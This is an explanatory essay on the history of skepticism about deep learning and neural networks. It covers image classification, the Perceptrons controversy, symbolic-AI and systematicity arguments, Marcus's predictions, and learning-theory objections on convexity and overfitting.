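# Why computer scientists doubted deep learning, and why progress such as image classification was underestimated

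## Image classification and neural networks: the background

Image classification is the task of labeling a whole image with the name of the object it shows, chosen from a fixed list of categories. For decades it was a standard example of something people do easily and computers do badly, until deep learning changed that. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, usually on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the program's answers fit a set of examples. Many computer scientists doubted that this method could do hard tasks at all, but by about 2017 deep networks had matched people on the main test of image classification.

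### What the task asks of a machine

The MIT textbook chapter *Object Recognition* treats a classifier as a mathematical function that takes an image and returns a probability for each category. If the categories are cat, dog and car, the output for one photograph might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the answer is "cat". The function does not have to locate the cat or count how many there are.

The difficulty of image classification lies in the input. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) describes a digital image as a two-dimensional array of numbers that, to a computer, mean nothing except color and illumination. A small color photograph, 200 pixels by 200, holds 120,000 of these numbers. If a cat is slightly further left in the frame, the numbers along its outline change, and if the light is dimmer, nearly all of them do. Two pictures of the same cat, one on a sofa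 at noon and one on a lawn at dusk, can therefore differ more in their numbers than pictures of the cat and a dog on the same sofa. Members of the same category also vary: in Li and Krishna's example, a dog may be a poodle or a chihuahua, and may be running after a ball or standing still with a bandana around its neck.

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, tested how much this variation matters. They built a deliberately crude model of the first stage of visual processing in the primate brain, with no mechanism for handling changes in position, size or pose. After training on 30 examples per category, the model got 67% right on Caltech101, a set of photographs in 102 categories that was then widely used as a test. This matched or beat the best published systems. They then tested it on telling cars from planes in computer-generated pictures,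 which sounds far easier. As they varied the position, size and pose of the objects, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. People had composed most of the Caltech101 photographs, and certain backgrounds tended to go with certain objects, so a program could do well on them without being able to recognize objects despite such changes.

### From a summer project to a byword for difficulty

Early researchers did not expect this, as a well-known story about Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, illustrates. In the version in the hidden caption of a 2014 xkcd web comic, Minsky told a couple of undergraduates in the 1960s to make a computer identify the objects in a scene, and expected them to finish by the end of the summer. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) says that Minsky set out to solve artificial visual perception in one summer project.

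In *The Summer Vision Project*, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert (1966) proposed to build "a significant part of a visual system" and divided the work among eleven named people. The programs would first split a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. In July the group would work only on balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups.

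In *50 years of computer vision*, the computer scientist Matthew Turk (2016) recalls being in a class where Minsky said that the group had not been so naive, and that the memo described one specific early goal and never promised object recognition in general. Minsky had an obvious interest in saying so, but the memo's wording supports him. Still, the group planned to move from plain bricks in July to tools and cups soon afterwards, which suggests that they did not expect serious trouble.

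In their *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called past attempts at computer analysis of scenes, with very few exceptions, "rather fruitless". Most of those programs cleaned up the picture, found edges, grouped the edges into objects and named the objects, always in that order. Errors carried over from each stage to the next, and by the end they overwhelmed the result. Even three dull white cubes on a dark background were difficult to analyze, because brightness readings across the scene showed the true edges but also highlights, shadow boundaries, a reflection of one cube in another and a spot of dirt.

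David Marr, who joined the MIT laboratory in the 1970s and became its leading theorist of vision, wrote that "in the 1960s almost no one realized that machine vision was difficult". In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, he argued that people are so good at seeing that no one who had not tried it suspected that even extracting edges might be hard. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, dates the realization to the early 1970s and adds that introspection does not help, because people cannot observe their own visual system at work. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, said in a 2020 interview (*Jitendra Malik*, Lex Fridman Podcast) that chess players, by contrast, think consciously and so notice the difficulty. These accounts agree closely, but they are insiders' recollections and diagnoses, and nobody surveyed the field in 1966.

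By the 2010s, image classification, once thought easy, had a reputation for being hard. In an xkcd strip, someone asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a user's photo was taken in a national park and whether it shows a bird. The programmer says the first check will take a few hours, but the second will need a research team and five years.

### Two ways to build a classifier

Modern classifiers learn from labeled examples. They differ in who decides what to measure in the image.

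With hand-designed features, a researcher decides what the program measures in a picture. For each small patch, the program might count how many edges run in each direction, and the counts for all the patches form a summary of the image. IEEE's *Object recognition* names two methods of this kind that became standard, SIFT and HOG, both of which record local patterns of brightness change that persist when the scale or lighting changes. A simple learning program then learns to weight the measurements so that they separate cats from dogs. This approach appealed to researchers because they could build in human knowledge about light and shape from the start. The drawback, according to Li and Krishna, is that a good template has to reflect a huge variety of images, too many for anyone to design templates from by hand.

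A neural network takes an image's pixels as input and learns during training which features to detect, so programmers don't specify even simple ones such as edges. Each unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. A layer is a set of units at the same depth, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The adjustment is essential because without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Bohannon (2014), in a report for the journal *Science*, describes how a trained network processes a photograph of a dog. Early layers pick out edges between dark and light areas, later layers respond to more complex features, and the last layer answers the question "dog or not a dog?"

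Training starts with weights set at random and corrects them. The smallest network that shows how has one input, two weights in a row and one output:

- The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.3, so the first unit outputs 0.3. The second weight is 2, so the network outputs 0.6. The picture shows a cat, and the right output for a cat is 1.
- A common measure of error is the square of the gap, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
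- Raising the output by a tiny amount would lower this error by 0.8 times that amount (the slope of a square is twice the gap).
- The first weight affects the output by way of the second, which doubles its effect. Raising the first weight by a tiny amount would therefore lower the error by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times that amount.
- The training program moves the weight a small step in that direction, say a tenth of 1.6. The weight goes from 0.3 to 0.46, the output from 0.6 to 0.92, and the error from 0.16 to 0.0064.

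In practice the program would correct the second weight in the same step. This method of working out each weight's share of the error, from the output back toward the input, is called backpropagation. It applies the chain rule of calculus while keeping track of the intermediate results, and according to Columbia University's teaching text on neural networks for vision, it cuts the computation by orders of magnitude. Real training repeats the correction for millions of weights over many images.

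Convolution reduces the number of weights a network needs. A single unit connected to every number in the 200-by-200 color photograph would need 120,000 weights, and what it learned about a cat's ear in the top left corner would not help it recognize an ear in the bottom right. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the whole image, using the same weights at every position. A 3-by-3-pixel filter needs only 27 weights for a color image, and it responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

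### Training sets, test sets and top-5 error

A program learns from labeled images called the training set. Good results on these images prove little, since the program could store every picture with its label. Researchers therefore hold back other labeled images, called the test set, and count the program's mistakes on them. They want the program to perform well on examples not used in training, which is called generalization.

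A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare systems and track progress. The main benchmark for image classification was the ImageNet challenge, a contest held every year from 2010 to 2017. Systems trained on about 1.2 million labeled photographs and then sorted other photographs into 1,000 categories. The organizers, including Russakovsky, Berg and Li (2014), counted more than fifty participating institutions in the first years.

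That contest usually scored systems by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. It allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label, even when it showed several things. If a picture of a desk is labeled "keyboard" and the program's first guess is the coffee mug next to it, the program has not really made a mistake. Even with five guesses, a program that picked at random from the 1,000 possible labels would have a top-5 error of 99.5%.

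Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a low error shows only that a program does well on a particular collection of images. Yuille and Kersten (2026) note in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* that vision programs in general struggle with images from a significantly different source.

### Three waves of interest

Neural networks were invented long before they succeeded. Researchers took them up in the 1950s, the 1980s and the 2010s, and largely dropped them in between.

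- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt introduces the perceptron, an early network for recognizing patterns. Turing Post's history of the field has it running on a room-sized IBM 704.
- 1969: Minsky and Papert, the pair behind the vision work at MIT, publish *Perceptrons*, a book about what such networks cannot do. Research is already fizzling out, and no one has an effective method for training several layers.
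- 1980: Kunihiko Fukushima proposes a layered network for vision, modeled on findings about the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish the account of backpropagation that makes it widely known. Paul Werbos had described the idea in the 1970s.
- 1989: Yann LeCun and colleagues use backpropagation to train a network similar to Fukushima's, and the convolutional network is born.
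- 1990s and 2000s: Most of the field loses interest. Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber and a few others carry on.
- 2012: A convolutional network from Hinton's group wins the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin.

The main design features of neural networks hardly changed between the 1980s and 2012. LeCun told Bohannon that the theory had been ready for decades but that researchers had lacked the computers and the data. A network needed millions of labeled images, and even the supercomputers of the 1980s did not have the speed or memory to process them.

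### Will not work, or will not work soon

LeCun's explanation suggests that "skepticism" about deep learning can mean two things. It can mean doubting that the method can work at all, perhaps because training will get stuck on bad solutions or because no arrangement of weights can hold the kind of knowledge that recognition requires. A single system that does a task well refutes this claim for that task, whenever it arrives. Skepticism can also mean doubting that deep learning will work soon, which is a forecast that depends on matters outside the method, such as the price of computing and the supply of labeled photographs. If LeCun is right about the 1980s, a skeptic at the time would have been correct to say that convolutional networks would not be naming everyday objects in photographs within ten years, but wrong to say that they never would.

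People often confused the two. The xkcd strip's punch line contrasts the easy with the "virtually impossible", yet the programmer asks for only five years. The programmer's doubt is also about the task, whatever the method. The forecast was already out of date when the strip appeared. Flickr, the photo-sharing site, replied that its engineers had already spent about a year training deep convolutional networks to recognize more than 1,000 things, and that the networks recognized birds well. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called the bird check "trivially easy".

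Both kinds of doubt also depend on how well a system must perform before it counts as working. In the 2020 interview, Malik described a "fallacy of the successful first step". Malik roughly estimated that in many vision problems, half of the solution takes a minute and 90% takes a day, but 99% may take five years and 99.99% may take longer than a lifetime. An image search can return a few wrong pictures without hurting anyone, but a car that relies on computer vision at 60 miles per hour needs even the last fraction of a percent to be solved.

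## The case from symbolic AI and cognitive science

One long-standing objection to neural networks rests on a theory of thinking. Researchers in symbolic AI, who led the field from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, build intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic. They held that thinking means rearranging symbols according to rules, roughly as in algebra, and that a network has no symbols to rearrange, only connection weights. Their rivals, the connectionists, expected intelligence to come from networks of simple units that learn.

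Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known recent defender of symbols, explains symbol manipulation with school algebra in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). If x = y + 2 and y = 12, then x is 14. Working this out takes variables (x and y), an operation (addition) and a binding, which is the temporary assignment of 12 to y. The same rule works for y = 7,305,118, even if the solver has never seen that number. A word processor's "copy" command likewise works on documents that didn't exist when it was programmed. A network that learns from examples isn't guaranteed to work on new cases, and it may go badly wrong on one that resembles nothing in its training set.

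This argument was not mainly about images. Marcus concedes that purely symbolic programs were poor at recognizing images and speech, and he describes deep learning as fundamentally a technique for recognizing patterns. But one attack on neural networks, supported by proofs, did concern images.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book is best known for a function called XOR, short for "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For a picture of two pixels, computing XOR means checking whether they differ.

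Take a single unit with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a threshold t. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above t, and 0 otherwise. Each of the four cases puts a condition on these numbers:

- Inputs 0 and 0 should give 0. The sum is 0, so t must be zero or more.
- Inputs 1 and 0 should give 1, so w₁ must be above t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 should give 1, so w₂ must be above t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 should give 0, so w₁ + w₂ must not be above t.

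Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t and the last condition fails. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

A hidden layer, meaning a layer between the inputs and the output, removes the problem with just two units. Both add up the inputs, but unit A has a threshold of 0.5, so it gives 1 when at least one input is 1, while unit B has a threshold of 1.5, so it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit subtracts B from A and gives 1 if the result is above 0.5.

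| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | A minus B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The perceptrons that Minsky and Papert analyzed were more capable than a single unit. They had many fixed detectors, each connected to some points of the image, and one layer of trainable weights that combined the detectors' outputs. A detector connected to both pixels can compute XOR by itself, so Minsky and Papert asked how many points a detector must be connected to. For some tasks, as *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains, the number grows with the size of the image. These tasks include parity, which is telling whether the number of black points is odd or even (XOR is parity for two points), and connectedness, which is telling whether a figure is all in one piece. To compute connectedness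 on an image of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs detectors that are each connected to many hundreds of points. This defeats the purpose of the design, which was to combine small local measurements.

Their simplest proof about connectedness is also based on XOR. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. No detector covers both ends. If a positive total of votes means "connected" and the original figure gets a total of −1, each change must add more than 1 for the perceptron to classify the joined figure correctly. When both ends change, the detectors at each end react exactly as they did before, so the total comes to more than +1 and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

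An ordinary program can easily check whether a figure is all in one piece. It finds a black point, marks every black point that touches it, and repeats this from each newly marked point until there are no more to mark. If any black points remain unmarked, the figure is in more than one piece. Minsky and Papert were surprised by how little memory such a program needs, and the contrast with perceptrons made conventional computing look very appealing.

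David Block, a colleague of the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see such things either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. This is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of what people see at a glance. But people can also count the dots one by one, and symbolic researchers thought networks could not do that kind of step-by-step work.

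All these proofs concern machines with a single layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers. They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers could represent more but lacked a good way to train them, so the guess was reasonable, though wrong. In 1986, researchers using backpropagation reported a network that had learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so laboriously. Even Marcus calls the book's doubts about more complex networks "unduly pessimistic" in hindsight.

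### How a result about one layer became a verdict on all networks

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority, because the book's proofs left the matter open.

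The chronology in the earlier thesis supports this, because most of the people who might have answered the book had already stopped working on networks. Bernard Widrow at Stanford had turned to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the research institute SRI had stopped in 1966, when its money ran out. Rosenblatt was still building Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. But his main backer, the Office of Naval Research, could give only about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that from 1964 to 1974, 75% of the AI research money from ARPA and the Air Force went to a small symbolic group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Five years later, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon,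 two founders of symbolic AI, listed "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own hypothesis.

Minsky and Papert's accounts of the book changed with the popularity of neural networks. In 1981, when few people worked on networks, Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, and that it had "put a stop to those". In 1988, when networks were popular again, Papert stressed that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favor, and wrote that the AI field had appropriated it as proof against all networks. But he admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and to thinking that people were wasting money and effort on misleading applications.

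Olazaran goes further and argues that neither side's case was intrinsically superior before the controversy closed. That is harder to accept, because although both sides were guessing about networks with several trainable layers, nobody could train such networks well, and digital computers, which ran symbolic programs easily, were improving fast. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless at the time, even with the money to build it. The pessimism was sound as a forecast for the 1970s, but people mistakenly treated it as a permanent verdict and passed that mistake on through teaching. By the 1980s, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI's lean years in Communications of the ACM, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks, so students who learned the subject from those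 books never got to weigh the evidence. In 1995 a new standard textbook gave neural networks one chapter out of 27.

### Counting the citations

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure how long the symbolic lead lasted. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, and built two collections. Terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", a programming language based on logic, brought up 65,522 symbolic publications. Terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning" brought up 106,278 connectionist ones. They counted the publications cited in each collection, adjusted for the size of the whole database, and plotted the ratio from 1935 to 2005.

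Connectionist work leads at the start of the curve, when scientists first modeled nerve cells mathematically. Starting in the early 1960s, symbolic work gradually takes over, and connectionist work regains a clear lead in the mid-1990s. The team also mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". A clustering program split them into two groups, one with Hinton and LeCun and the other with Minsky and Newell.

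The mid-1990s date seems early, because neural networks remained marginal in AI until the 2010s. The search terms probably explain much of the gap. "Artificial neural network" matches papers by engineers and chemists who used a small network to fit data, whatever their views on intelligence. The search would also include papers that mention perceptrons only to dismiss them. The collapse of the market for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, could also have changed the ratio. Neither list has terms for Bayesian networks or support vector machines, two statistical methods that attracted many researchers then. The curve therefore supports the claim that symbolic AI dominated for about three decades, but it is much weaker evidence that connectionists had won by 1995, because a field can abandon expert systems without taking up neural networks.

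The researchers also drew on three anonymous interviews with French computer scientists who had all taken part in the revival of neural networks. Their testimony is vivid but comes from the side that prevailed. One recalls that Alex Krizhevsky, the graduate student who presented the winning network in 2012, seemed "like he was 17" and did not understand the experts' questions. The story has probably been embellished in retelling.

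### John loves the girl

When neural networks came back in the 1980s, cognitive scientists raised an objection unrelated to training. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property of human thought systematicity and argued that a theory of the mind has to explain it.

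The symbolic view easily explains why someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The thought has parts (John, the girl, loving) and a structure with one place for the lover and another for the loved. Anyone who has the parts and the structure can swap John and the girl. In a network with a separate unit for each whole thought, training might make only one of the units work, because nothing in the design links them. The result would be a mind that can think one thought but not the other. Training on both would fix this pair, but only because someone included both. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an account in which systematicity follows from the way the mind is built.

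They granted that networks can learn, recognize patterns and produce almost any mapping from inputs to outputs. They also accepted that a network could serve as the hardware of a symbolic mind, as neurons presumably do. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the dilemma this leaves for connectionists. Connectionism fails as a theory of the mind if networks cannot explain systematicity, and it is no alternative to the symbolic theory if they explain it by implementing a system of symbols.

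Chalmers, in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), replied that the argument rules out too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn reason about networks with one unit per concept, then extend their conclusion to all networks with hardly any further argument. If this extension were valid, no network could have thoughts built from meaningful parts, even one that implements a symbolic computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that such networks are possible, so the extension must be invalid. Chalmers attributes the error to their neglect of distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activity across many units. Such a pattern has internal structure, and small differences within it can affect what happens later in the network.

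Chalmers backed this up with an experiment. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into single patterns of activity. A second network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive form, such as "Michael is loved by John", without first unpacking the words. The second network therefore operated on the structure of a sentence without handling separate symbols for its parts.

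Critics answered that other early networks of this kind were much less systematic than people. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also asked why human thought *must* be systematic, and Chalmers showed only that a network *can* learn an operation that respects structure. The question about the mind stayed open, but the argument was of little use for predicting what networks would be able to do, because a network that "merely" implements symbols can still perform the task. It also gave no reason to expect networks to fail at image classification, since choosing one label for a photograph does not require working out who loves whom.

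### Marcus's predictions and how they turned out

Marcus applied the argument to deep learning and made it easier to test. In November 2012, weeks after a deep network won the ImageNet challenge, he wrote in the *New Yorker* that there was good reason to be excited about the method's ability to recognize images and syllables. But he compared it to a better ladder, which does not necessarily get you to the moon. He wrote that deep learning had no obvious way of performing logical inferences and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling".

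In 2018, Marcus, in *Deep Learning*, a paper subtitled "A Critical Appraisal", set out ten limits of the method. They included its hunger for data, its trouble with nested structure such as that of sentences, and its inability to tell causes from correlations. The Nautilus essay followed in 2022. By the end of 2026 his main checkable claims had fared very differently:

- Radiology. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus replied in 2022 that it had not replaced a single one. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, so Marcus was right about the job. Reading a scan is only part of that job, though, and the survival of the profession does not show who reads scans better.
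- Logic and arithmetic. The 2012 remark about logical inference and the 2022 claim that deep learning struggles even with arithmetic are both out of date. In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics.
- Common sense. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave the language model GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice. The model continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Later models handle that story easily, though they still make confident mistakes elsewhere.
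- Data. Training still consumes enormous amounts of it. But a trained language model can now pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which weakens the complaint considerably.
- NetHack. In a 2021 contest to play this dungeon game, which generates a new dungeon every time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of about 3 to 1. The result stands, but it is weak evidence about networks built five years later.
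- Unusual situations. Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road, and warned that cars relying on deep learning might never be safe enough. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Rare events remain the hard part of the problem, but they have not kept such cars off the road.
- Scaling. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits", because larger models were improving little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As a forecast about reasoning, this was badly wrong.

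Marcus does not accept that last judgment. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he stood by the essay and said he would raise the same concerns again. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is narrower than the one most readers took from a title about hitting a wall, and progress on particular tasks cannot refute it. He has a better point about how the progress came about. The scaling laws he was criticizing concerned larger networks trained on more text, and much of the later gain in reasoning came from further training by trial and error and from letting models work through a problem at length before answering.

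Marcus also defends his position by arguing that the successful systems are not purely neural. The 2022 essay recommends hybrids of neural networks and symbols, and counts two celebrated deep learning successes, AlphaGo and AlphaFold2, as hybrids. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, combined deep networks with tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s that works through possible moves and replies. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used carefully designed representations of three-dimensional structure. Marcus has since extended the argument to language models that write and run code to do calculations. In the interview, he compared language models to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to slow deliberation, and suggested that combining them would get researchers part of the way.

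This defense is partly right. A program that a model writes and runs is symbol manipulation in the same sense as the algebra example, and it makes long calculations much more reliable. But the network itself learned to write the program and to judge when one would help, which is very different from researchers building symbolic reasoning in by hand. People also use calculators, and that doesn't show they can't think without one. The models don't always need to run code, either. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by writing proofs in ordinary language without running any code. If "hybrid" covers every network that can use a computer, the claim is hard to refute but predicts very little. Image classification gives the claim no support, since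 the network that won in 2012 went from pixels to labels with no symbolic reasoning in between.

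## The case from learning theory: no guarantee of a good solution, and too many parameters

Learning theorists, who study mathematically what programs can learn from examples, had two doubts about neural networks. They knew that a large enough network could represent almost any rule, including one for telling cats from dogs, but nobody could prove that training wouldn't stop at a bad set of weights. Even if training succeeded, a network with more weights than examples seemed likely to memorize the examples and fail on new ones.

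### Valleys that training cannot leave

We can picture the error as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it. Backpropagation computes the slope, and the training program takes a small step downhill. If the landscape is a single bowl, small enough steps lead to the bottom from any starting point. Mathematicians call such a landscape convex, meaning that between any two points on the surface, the surface never rises above the straight line joining them.

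Even a tiny network fails this test. The network in the earlier backpropagation example has an input of 1, two weights in a row and a target of 1, so its error is (1 − w₁w₂)². The error is zero when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are 0 and the error is 1. The surface there is above the line joining the two solutions, so training this network is non-convex optimization.

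This landscape has a hump but no bad valley. Training can get stuck, however, even with a single unit that multiplies an input of 1 by a weight w and turns negative results into zero. If the target is 1, the best weight is w = 1. But if training starts at w = −0.5, the output is 0 and stays 0 when w changes slightly, so the slope is zero and training never changes the weight. A point that no small change can improve on is called a local minimum, and it is a poor one if much better solutions exist elsewhere. Nobody knew how many poor local minima a network with millions of weights might have.

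In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest supported this worry with a proof. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights would make a network of just three threshold units fit a given set of examples. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A training method that is both fast and certain to succeed on any data was therefore probably out of reach.

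Support vector machines avoided the difficulty. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) traces their invention to Bell Labs in 1991, when a colleague named Bernhard decided to implement an algorithm by the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. Guyon and Vapnik worked in the same group as Yann LeCun, who was developing convolutional networks.

A support vector machine classifies a new image by comparing it with each training image and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. Training looks for the boundary between two categories that leaves the widest margin to the nearest examples. In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton called the method a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, because it has fixed features and only one layer of trainable weights. This structure makes the training problem convex, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the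 same classifier. Hinton acknowledged that support vector machines took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

### More weights than data

The worry about memorization comes from the fact that a rule can fit the examples by luck. Someone who guesses ten coin tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If 1,000 people guess, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 62%, even if none of them has any skill at guessing. Similarly, a program in training searches a huge number of possible rules for one that fits the examples. The more rules it can choose from, the weaker the evidence that a rule that fits will also work on new examples.

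Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to measure this freedom of choice. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. A single threshold unit with two inputs can produce all eight patterns of yes and no on three points that do not lie in a line. On any four points, it fails to produce at least one pattern, such as XOR, so its VC dimension is 3.

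A standard generalization bound uses this number. For a yes-or-no question and n training examples drawn at random, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[ (d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]

Here d is the VC dimension, test error is the true error rate on new examples from the same source, and δ is the small chance that the examples are misleading. The test error exceeds the training error by at most an amount that grows with the classifier's freedom and shrinks as the number of examples increases. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik turned this idea into a method for choosing a classifier, which balances the training error against the freedom needed to achieve it instead of minimizing the training error alone. The method improved predictions on handwritten zip codes, a task on which LeCun was testing his networks.

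The network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images. For networks of this kind, the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights or more. If the VC dimension is 60 million, it is 50 times the number of training images. The theory then cannot rule out that the network could fit any labels, and the bound on its test error is above 100%. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training and test error, the formula requires about 50 billion labeled photographs, roughly 40,000 times as many as the contest supplied.

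The network's builders, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, did a similar calculation in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The training labels therefore supplied about 12 million bits for 60 million weights, or a fifth of a bit per weight. They judged this too little to learn so many weights "without considerable overfitting", which means fitting accidents of the training set. To reduce overfitting, they trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and used dropout, which switches off units at random. They reported that without the copies, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

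### Two bets and a refused workshop

In 1995, Larry Jackel, who headed the Bell Labs group, made two bets with Vapnik, which Hinton described in his lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical explanation, with conditions and bounds, of why big networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that he would still win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

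Each lost the bet he had proposed. No such theory existed by 2000, and several groups were still publishing results from networks trained by backpropagation in 2005. Vapnik was right that the explanation would not come, but wrong that people would therefore give up the method. *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (KDnuggets, 2015), an account of a discussion he took part in, reports that he acknowledged deep learning's impressive practical results but said that it had the flavor of brute force. He suggested that good ideas come from God, who is clever, and that brute force comes from the devil.

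In the meantime, most of the field sided with Vapnik. A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that supporters of support vector machines answered paper after paper with "they're not convex!" This is one person's recollection of having papers rejected, but the complaint matches what people on both sides wrote at the time.

LeCun told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he and his allies proposed a deep learning workshop for the 2007 meeting of NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, and that the organizers refused. The group held a "pirate workshop" anyway, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and hundreds of people came. Cardon and colleagues add that the group drove participants to the Hyatt hotel in Vancouver, where they say LeCun gave his best-known attack on the demand for convexity, a talk called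 "Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?"

The talk was in fact part of the official program. VideoLectures' *NIPS Workshop on Efficient Machine Learning, Whistler 2007* (2007) includes it among the recordings of a regular conference workshop, and the news page of LeCun's Computational and Biological Learning Lab at New York University lists it separately from his talk at the rebel meeting. So the conference that had refused the workshop still gave LeCun, its critic, almost an hour to speak. LeCun gave Mitchell no reason for the refusal, and conferences turn down many proposals, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of hostility.

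### What LeCun said in Whistler

In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) told the audience that their community suffered from an "acute convexivitis epidemic". His best evidence came from an object recognition test with 291,600 training images and 58,320 test images of objects in varied positions against cluttered backgrounds. A support vector machine had no local minima to get stuck in, but even its best solution had an error rate of 43.3%. A convolutional network that received a pair of images, one for each eye, had an error rate of 7.8%.

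When LeCun's team replaced the network's last layer with a support vector machine trained on the remaining layers' output, the error fell to 5.9%. Convex training worked very well once a network had learned good features. It had failed on raw images because the features were bad, and its guarantee covers only the choice of weights for fixed features.

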